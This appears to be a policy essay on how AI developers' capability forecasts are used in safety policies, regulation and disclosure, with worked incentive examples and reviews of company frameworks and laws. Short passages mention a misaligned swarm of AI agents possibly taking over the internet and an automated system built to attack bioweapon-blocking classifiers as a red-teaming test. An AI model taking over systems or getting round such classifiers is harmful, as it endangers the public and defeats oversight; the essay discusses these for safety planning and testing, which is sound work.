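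But companies may exaggerate this danger. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Jared Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan says that companies rarely share such data, and that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Companies could therefore share at least some of what they had kept secret once a rival had done so.

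A forecast that a dangerous model will arrive soon can also give developers a reason to hurry. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may decide to build the model first if it expects one of them to build it within a year anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works better if the company leads, and that leading accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this strategy induces others to race too.

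Yet Amodei used a short forecast in his first essay to argue for slowing down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and proposed that companies limit their pace together. Whether a short forecast leads a company to speed up or slow down depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do. Keeping internal timelines out of governance would not remove the temptation to race, because the company would still have the forecast.

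### Critics of planning around dates

Some critics object to any reliance on forecasts, whoever makes them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have neither a suitable set of past cases nor a tested theory to derive these probabilities from. They think the estimates are therefore subjective judgements, which governments should not treat as evidence.

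This criticism is strongest for forecasts of the probability of extinction, the subject of their essay, because nobody can check the record of such forecasts. It is weaker for forecasts that a model will reach a stated score by a stated date, which people can check. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities fall in between, since testers may disagree for months about whether a model has one. But as the readiness calculation showed, unpredictability is a poor reason to wait if being late is much worse than being early.

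In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that governments should concentrate on making society resilient. Slow adoption is more relevant to jobs than to capability thresholds, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous as soon as one capable and malicious person has access to it. Resilience is attractive partly because it helps whichever forecast is right, but vaccines and stronger computer networks take time to build, so governments still have to decide how urgently to fund them.

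Redwood Research gave powerful AI only about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027, but thought it more likely than not to arrive within ten years and considered society massively underprepared. Someone can therefore reject a company's date and still think that preparation should not wait.

### The incentive problem in a simple example

Economists study this kind of problem with models in which an informed sender reports to a receiver who must act. Suppose a developer knows whether a dangerous capability will arrive within a year. A regulator knows only that the chance is 30 percent, and must decide whether to require a safeguard that costs the developer 1 unit. If the capability arrives without the safeguard, the harm is 5 units, of which the developer bears 0.5.

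| What the developer knows | Total cost with the safeguard | Total cost without it | Developer's cost with the safeguard | Developer's cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is near | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Capability is far | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The regulator wants the safeguard only if the capability is near. The developer is better off without it either way, so it reports "far" whatever it knows, and a regulator who understands this ignores the report. The regulator then requires the safeguard, because requiring it means a loss of 1 unit, against an average loss of 1.5 for not requiring it. If the regulator could rely on honest reports, the average loss would fall to 0.3, because the safeguard would be unnecessary seven times out of ten.

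The developer pays for those unnecessary safeguards, so it would also gain from being believed. But a less worried regulator, one that puts the chance at 10 percent, requires nothing unless it gets a credible warning. Without one, the developer loses 0.05 units on average. Honest reporting would double that to 0.1, so in this example the developer would rather keep its forecasts vague.

Now suppose that investors give the developer a bonus if they believe the capability is near. If it can report privately to each audience, it tells investors "near" and the regulator "far". If it must give everyone the same forecast, these incentives conflict. It always reports "far" when the bonus is below 0.5 units and always reports "near" when the bonus is above 1 unit. Between those values, it does best by telling the truth. A real bonus would fall within that range only by luck, but requiring a single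 forecast at least stops a company from tailoring its forecast to each audience.

A penalty can also give the developer a reason to report honestly. Hiding that a capability is near saves the developer 0.5 units, so the expected penalty must be larger than that. If the regulator can prove the deception only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 2 units, or twice the cost of the safeguard. In reality the developer has only a probability, and a capability honestly forecast at 10 percent will still arrive one time in ten, so a regulator that fined every developer whose forecast was wrong would punish honest ones too.

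Reactions to the METR report fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people inside the companies had long been warning that their private information pointed to short timelines, but that many outsiders, including Patel and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, changed their views only after METR had looked. METR also supplied new data, so this is not a clean test of whether it mattered who gave the warning.

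### Letting forecasts tighten safeguards but not loosen them

One remedy is to let developers use their forecasts to introduce safeguards earlier, but not to postpone or drop them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends the first use, asking companies to forecast the capabilities of future models and test them earlier in development.

The rule removes the incentive to claim that a danger is far away. It should apply to any forecast used to justify loosening a safeguard, including forecasts that a danger is near, such as the one that helped justify Anthropic's February 2026 revision.

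However, asymmetric use doesn't encourage developers to reveal what they know. If a forecast can only add burdens, the easiest course for a developer is to give no forecast, or to predict a distant date and accept the default. The rule therefore works best when developers are required to forecast and someone else sets the defaults. The rule also produces more false alarms. A regulator can limit these by letting an early safeguard lapse once adequate tests show that the new model is below the threshold, because the developer would then be relying on a measurement rather than a forecast.

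False alarms do the most harm when they lead to a long pause, so a regulator might reasonably want evidence from outside the company before imposing a pause and before lifting it.

### Keeping score

A forecast needs a range, a probability and stated assumptions before anyone can hold its author to it. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to guess what the prediction meant. Phrases such as "we expect" suggested a probability above 50 percent and others suggested less, so Redwood assumed about 50 percent. It also proposed treating the prediction as clearly wrong if AI still obviously cannot automate AI research, or other work of comparable breadth, by the start of July 2027.

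A range may also be more believable than a date. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender whose interests partly differ from the receiver's can credibly convey only coarse information. So a regulator may learn something from a developer's forecast of "within two years" even when it would have no reason to believe "next March".

Once the outcome is known, anyone can grade the forecast with a scoring rule. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecasts that Redwood Research compared would score as follows:

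| Forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, the figure assumed for Anthropic | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 percent, Redwood Research's estimate | 0.88 | 0.004 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a company believes the probability is p and reports r, its expected score is

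(r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when r = p. A company that believes 10 percent but announces 50 percent worsens its expected score by 0.16.

This works only if the company cares enough about the score. Suppose each penalty point costs the company k units, and raising its reported probability r from 0 to 1 would bring in g units of investment. If its actual estimate is p, its best report is p + g/(2k), up to a maximum of 1. With k = 1 and g = 0.4, it exaggerates by 20 percentage points. A published table of scores might embarrass a company, but that is unlikely to outweigh billions of dollars in funding.

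A single result is also weak evidence of which forecast was better. The 50 percent forecast was better than the 6 percent one if the true chance was above 28 percent, which nobody can determine from one event. Several interim predictions would help much more. Five independent predictions made at 50 percent would be about 19 times as likely to all fail with true chances of 10 percent as with true chances of 50 percent. Redwood Research found few such predictions from Anthropic, so it sketched its own path to powerful AI by March 2027. On that path, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026 and about five times as productive by September, and would automate research engineering by December.

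Forecasts are harder to score if people act on them. A company might predict a dangerous capability within a year, slow down because of the prediction, and then appear to have been wrong. Dated records should therefore include conditions, such as "if training continues as planned", and scorers should leave out predictions whose conditions did not hold. A company worried about rivals could deposit the record with a regulator and publish it a year later.

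### Bringing in other forecasters

Combining several companies' estimates into one forecast limits how much any one company can gain by exaggerating, especially if the forecast is the median. But combining estimates removes less error when the companies tend to be wrong in the same direction. If five companies' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their estimates reduces the variance of the error by only about a third, and the total reduction would never exceed 40 percent however many similar companies were added.

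Averaging companies' forecasts can also understate the chance that at least one of them reaches a threshold. Suppose three companies each give themselves a 10 percent chance of reaching it within a year. The average is 10 percent, but if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets there is about 27 percent. A government worried about the first arrival needs the higher figure.

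Outside forecasters usually have less money at stake than developers, but the surprise at METR's findings shows how much they depend on developers for information. Some also belong to the same social and professional circles as developers, so their forecasts may be less independent than they look.

Embedded evaluators would combine outside judgement with inside information. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third parties ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his admission that people at Anthropic are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in the company's long safety reports. Amodei reported that, by November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

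Without knowing the right date itself, an evaluator could check whether the forecast a company gives its regulator matches the one it uses to buy computing power. This would directly address the problem of companies telling different audiences different things. METR's 11-week study was a partial trial of the inside access such a check would need. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to criticise it, so access required by law would be more reliable.

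### Proposals for telling governments and the public

Belfield's paper has the most detailed proposal for disclosing forecasts. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that the companies could not publish. Belfield suggests that before a major training run, these companies could disclose the run's computing power and expected dates, a description of the training data, how capable they expect the model to be, and whether they expect it to approach a risk threshold.

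A government could compare these items, because the computing power, training time and amount of data together suggest roughly how capable the model will be. If a company planned an enormous training run but forecast a modest model, officials could ask why. After training, they could compare the forecast with the result. Belfield answers the objection about paperwork by saying that companies already have this information. For commercially sensitive details, the paper recommends weighing the harm to the company against the public benefit, and disclosing them only to the government where necessary.

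Most other proposals would have developers report facts about existing models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier ai development* would have a company disclose that it had reached a major new capability, but not how. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) calls on developers to quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware, along with whistleblower protections, so that governments know when to restrain development before catastrophically dangerous systems exist.

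Forecasts are harder to check than facts, but a report that a capability has already arrived leaves no time to build a safeguard first. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* lists forecasts, along with benchmark and survey results, as information that companies should share. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to estimate timelines.

Measurements of the development process are a possible compromise. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and published its own figures. The first is how much AI research and development AI performs. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The second is how well people can oversee and intervene in the actions of AI agents, and the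 third is how the company divides its computing power among different uses. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Mike Wheatley (2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

Outsiders can use the three to make a forecast, though none is itself a forecast. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates almost all of it by the end of that year. Outsiders can change the assumptions behind such a projection, which they can't do with a date that a company announces. But the data still come from Anthropic, and its models grade their own contribution, so the company's plan to have embedded evaluators monitor the figures is important.

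Governments may need to see more than companies are willing to publish. After METR's report appeared, a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December because the redacted material could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case against publication did not rule out showing the committee the report in confidence. Byrne seems right, because the risk that rivals will read a forecast is a reason to control who sees it, and a confidential copy would still let an outsider compare the company's expectations with its preparations.

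## Forecasts in company safety policies

AI companies have mostly based their safety policies on tests, with forecasts in a supporting role. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to trace. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and used forecasts differently in several of them.

### Anthropic's first buffer

The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) combined a sixfold safety buffer with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

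The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests. Suppose that models become dangerous at 12 units of effective compute. With a threefold buffer, the warning threshold would be 4 units, and a model could pass at 3.9 and reach 15.6 before anyone tested it again. Anthropic's sixfold buffer puts the threshold at 2 units, so a model that passes at 1.9 is tested again at 7.6, still below the dangerous level.

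Anthropic later set a target of about a month for testing and deciding. The sixfold buffer left a margin of at least a factor of 1.5. That would comfortably cover the month if effective compute grew ninefold in a year, but if it grew 81-fold, the margin would be nearly gone by the time the results came in.

Anthropic also promised to make internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood that the new model would reach the next safety level. The only stated purpose of these forecasts was to inform people such as executives and the board. Anthropic separately promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and this commitment did not depend on a predicted date.

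Outsiders can now check one forecast in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The company expected its commitments for the next safety level to become binding constraints in "the next year or two", and it activated the corresponding protections 20 months later, as a precaution.

### Informal forecasts between rounds of testing

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

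Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy. In one domain, its staff had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than designing the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right. But in that domain, the company had not put the policy's most precise safety margin into practice, and outsiders know this because the company told them. The text of a policy shows only what a company promised to do. Anthropic now promises that a third party will review about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though it does not promise a review of whether the outcomes were safe.

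A forecasting step replaced the buffer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), testers had to estimate how much widely available techniques might improve a model, and how it would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. Anthropic called these estimates informal and hoped to improve them until they were reliable enough for judging risk, a fairly clear admission that they were not yet.

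Passing the tests also required a prediction. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances" in methods that a moderately resourced group could use. This was meant to leave some margin in case someone stole the model and improved it in the following months. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Uncertainty about the future therefore led to more protection, whereas it leads to less when a regulator must prove that a danger is near before acting.

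The policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, add a buffer case by case. If a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than fourfold growth until stronger protections were in place. For AI research, Anthropic added an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. The company aimed to have met, or nearly met, a stronger security standard by the time a model reached this checkpoint. Missing this target would not have stopped development.

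### The "observe or expect" clause

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, gives expectations more weight. One way to meet its AI research threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

Those words first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. Five weeks earlier, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set the threshold at the point where the company determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That wording covered what a model could do and did not mention what the company expected to happen. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

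The idea appeared before the phrase did, in the detailed thresholds of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which covered a doubling that the company had "observed or projected". Version 3.0 left out projected doublings, and version 3.1 restored them in different words.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. In a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years produce 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Progress has doubled in pace if a single year brings 81-fold growth. In general,

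pace relative to baseline = log(actual growth) / log(baseline growth).

Growth of 18-fold, twice the normal gain, is therefore only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

The definition is demanding. If AI speeds up research but computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81-fold growth, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

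The result also depends heavily on the baseline. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, so doubling that pace would mean growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. Against that baseline, 81-fold growth is only about 1.2 times the normal pace. The ninefold figure is an illustration, so nobody outside the company can use it to work out when the threshold applies.

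In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy made the threshold for AI-accelerated progress harder to meet. Until then, progress had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If growth would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace, since ninefold growth equals two threefold increases. That would have met the test even though progress had not visibly accelerated. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company had seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress may simply continue, whereas the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

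Anthropic doesn't state in the clause how likely a doubling must be, or how soon it must come, before the company counts as expecting it. In ordinary English, people expect something when they think it more likely than not. But acting at 50 percent is right only if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, and few people would claim that about automated AI research. The vagueness left much to the company's judgement in November 2026, when it announced that it had met the threshold based on its expectations.

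### What the trigger brings about

The consequences of meeting the threshold have become lighter. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress required, at a minimum, security that would protect the model's weights from states. Version 3.4 instead recommends that level of security to the whole industry. At the threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and publish its findings, subject to outside review.

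A promise to delay development remains in an appendix, but it depends on more forecasts. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has built, or will imminently build, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such evidence about competitors will probably be rare, because they keep their plans secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions hold.

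Anthropic gave up its broader promises because of what it called a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The change was smaller than it appeared. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, point out that the policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. From 2024 it applied if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could therefore have relaxed its safeguards under the old policy because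 of a forecast about another developer's model.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but liked it more on closer reading. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that leaves promises in its policy that it won't fulfill. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted more scrutiny. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without also becoming more transparent. In their view, Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

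Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is much harsher, concluding that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. This seems a little too strong, because Anthropic kept its existing protections as a unilateral commitment. But the argument from honesty also has a weakness, since a demanding promise can change what a company does. Anthropic credits its old policy with forcing the coordination that produced its weapons safeguards.

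### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

To replace some of that pressure, Anthropic publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not hard commitments, but the company promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to achieve it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to earlier goals.

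| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to retain customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as met on 2 April |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
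| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find ways around weapons safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The goal Anthropic met early was a real test of ability. The company built an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared its results with those of outside researchers who earn rewards for attacking them. The system equalled or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifier. It took one to two days, while the reward programmes had taken weeks or months.

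The other outcomes are more mixed. Anthropic postponed its study of extreme security to free staff for more general security work, and the prototype it built largely left out physical security. For the goal concerning its constitution, the public account of how Claude should behave, Anthropic tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. These explanations are sensible, but they come from the company that set the goals, did the work and graded the results.

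Anthropic gave a rough confidence level for four of these six goals, which makes them a small forecasting record. It was highly confident about the two April goals and finished both on time or within a day of the deadline. It was moderately confident about the red-teaming goal, which it met early, and about much of the constitution goal, which it retired. These outcomes fit the stated confidence reasonably well, but four goals are far too few to show that the company is well calibrated.

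In the October 2026 version of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, and several have target dates in or before January. However, the target date for its main security goal, a broad hardening of its systems against theft and tampering, is 1 July 2027. If early 2027 is the early end of the forecast, a cautious planner would prepare for that case, and the hardening may then come some months too late.

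In May, the company also doubted that isolated networks, one of the strongest protections it was studying, would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had begun using some of the necessary controls and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. A dated plan is useful partly because outsiders can see this kind of mismatch and ask about it.

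### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, allowed a forecast to trigger hardened security requirements. Forecasts have a smaller role in the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), which bases obligations on what a system can already do. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Systems that reach the "High" capability level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, and systems that reach the "Critical" level must also have them during development. The company can use a forecast to prepare, as it did for biology in June 2025.

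The difference matters most for self-improvement. OpenAI lists two ways to reach the Critical level. The leading indicator is an AI research scientist of superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is that models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would have built roughly three generations in the first three months, before it could confirm it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubled pace and can apply before the doubling happens, so on paper it should give much more warning.

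Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California and EU laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. New monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power required.

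In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it now requires reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

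A safety case for training is partly a forecast, because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI therefore relies on predictions more than the 2025 text suggests. If the burden is on the company to argue that training can safely continue, an uncertain forecast is a reason to stop and investigate. Under a rule that applies only once a model reaches a given capability level, training can go on despite the same uncertainty.

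### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds a forecast into the tests in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions. In the September 2025 version, early-warning tests have an alert threshold, a result that suggests a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The threshold provides a safety buffer measured in test performance. The first version, in 2024, was closer to Anthropic's scheme, with tests planned for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

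An alert threshold depends on an assumption about how fast models will improve. In a hypothetical case where the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 percent, models gain five points a month, and the company tests every three months, the company must set the alert at 65 percent or below. If the pace doubles to ten points a month, the alert must be set at 50 percent or below, and a model at a company that left it at 65 could pass the critical level before the next test.

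When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review. The plan may involve more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. The company reviews a full safety case before an outside release only if the model has reached the critical level. Because the alert triggers only preparation, a false alarm wastes fairly little effort. But the alert does little good if the safeguard takes longer to build than the model takes to get from the alert threshold to the critical level.

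The coding company Magic used a simpler alert in 2024. It said that once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability, it would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the models much further. A public benchmark is hard to manipulate in private and costs little to run, but general programming ability is only loosely related to any particular danger.

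### The wider pattern

Explicit forecasts are unusual in company safety policies. METR's comparison of twelve companies lists the timing and frequency of testing as a common element, but not forecasting. Still, a testing schedule implies a forecast. Microsoft promises to test at least every six months, which assumes that nothing dangerous will develop unnoticed between tests. Effective compute would triple in six months if it grew ninefold a year, and rise ninefold if it grew 81-fold a year. Testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute would adjust for this automatically, with the interval shrinking from about seven and a half months at the slower rate to less than four at the faster one.

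| Policy | Where a forecast enters | What it can bring about | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Estimates before each training run | Information for executives and the board | No decision attached |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Expected doubling of the pace of progress | The company's planned measures for automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
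| OpenAI, April 2025 | Preparation for capability levels | Early work on safeguards, which become obligatory when a system reaches the level | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Alert thresholds in early-warning tests | A response plan | Internal governance bodies |

Each of these policies leaves the decision to people inside the company, though Anthropic's provides somewhat more of a check on them than the others do. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of its rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report making that argument. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report.

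Once a model crosses the AI research threshold, the company must get an outside review of its report if the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer receives a nearly complete version and may publish criticisms. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that a report has omitted too much, so management can't prevent a review by deciding that the public version is good enough.

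## Forecasts in law and in proposals to limit the pace of development

Most laws on advanced AI do not require developers to forecast anything. The main exception is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must write a safety framework that includes estimates of when its models will reach higher levels of risk, and must give the European AI Office an unredacted copy.

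### Timeline estimates in the EU code

Signatories describe levels of danger as systemic risk tiers, which they usually define by what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), for each risk with such tiers, a signatory states when it reasonably foresees having a model above the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. A signatory whose best model is in the second tier for cyberattacks would estimate when it will have one in the third. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

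These estimates are mainly for planning. A tier's safeguards become due when a model reaches the tier, regardless of what the company predicted. Expectations matter more in Measure 1.3, which covers reviews of the framework. A signatory with a model on the market must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework will become inadequate, for instance because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. The review must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Looking 12 months ahead leaves enough time to build safeguards that take up to a year, but not the slowest ones, such as protection against state-backed theft.

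A recital in the code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that the available data are not yet sufficient to assess fully. Signatories accept that they should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. This is a modest kind of precaution, since the recital requires companies to look ahead without specifying how probable a danger must be before they act.

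According to another recital, the AI Office will understand information about a company's future developments as subject to change. This protects honest forecasters whose estimates turn out wrong, but it also makes it easier to submit a convenient estimate and revise it later. Companies must explain each update to their framework in a changelog, so officials could compare successive estimates and ask why a date had changed. However, the measures on timelines don't require anyone to score the estimates.

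### What a useful estimate would contain

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a blank form for these estimates. The developer fills in the probability that it will exceed its current tier within a stated number of months, then the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date, and gives its reasons. One example tier is defined by a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Outsiders could later check a forecast about a tier this specific.

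The 10th percentile is probably the most useful number on the form. In the readiness calculation, it is the date by which a safeguard should be ready if each month it is late does nine times as much harm as each month it is early. A plain range might not show this date. "Between six months and five years" would fit the wording of the code, but an official could not tell from it whether work on a safeguard with a 12-month lead time should already have begun.

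Expectations have a stronger role in another part of METR's example, under which the developer will not proceed with a model if the risks are unacceptable "or may soon be". A forecast could therefore stop a project, at least at a company that adopted this wording.

Completed estimates of this kind are hard to find in public. Signatories send the full framework to the AI Office, and METR's example provides for publishing summaries only as necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, have made informal public forecasts, but these are much less informative than the form. In its October roadmap, Anthropic considered it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in November that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity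 and Intelligence post* (2026). Both statements give the early end of a range without a probability, so a reader can't tell whether the date is the company's 10th percentile or its 1st.

### Pooled forecasts

The code lets signatories use forecasts they have made with other companies. In March 2026 a taskforce of signatories discussed pooled, anonymised industry forecasts, with the Forecasting Research Institute involved. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which covers the July meeting, mentions no decision about these forecasts. That meeting dealt with other subjects, including how to monitor models after release.

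Making companies' forecasts anonymous would remove much of the reason to exaggerate them, because investors could not tell which forecast was whose. It would also prevent outsiders from scoring individual companies or comparing their forecasts with their spending. A regulator could still make these checks itself if it kept the named forecasts and published only the combined one.

Anonymity may not hide much when there are few participants. If three companies publish the average of their forecasts, each can use its own forecast to work out the average of the other two. The companies would reveal less by publishing the median instead.

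Companies also define their own tiers. If one company's next tier is a model that helps novice hackers and another's is a model that attacks hardened networks unaided, the average of their forecast dates doesn't correspond to any single milestone. A pooled forecast needs a common milestone, which the AI Office or the forecasters would have to define first.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities, and to explain how they assess and reduce the risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. They don't have to say when a model might reach a threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It also relies on published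 safety plans and incident reports.

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that is still a guess about the future. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a developer could train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power after one year and a ninth after two. The laws would then miss models as capable as those they were written to cover. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, which is a sensible way to correct the guess.

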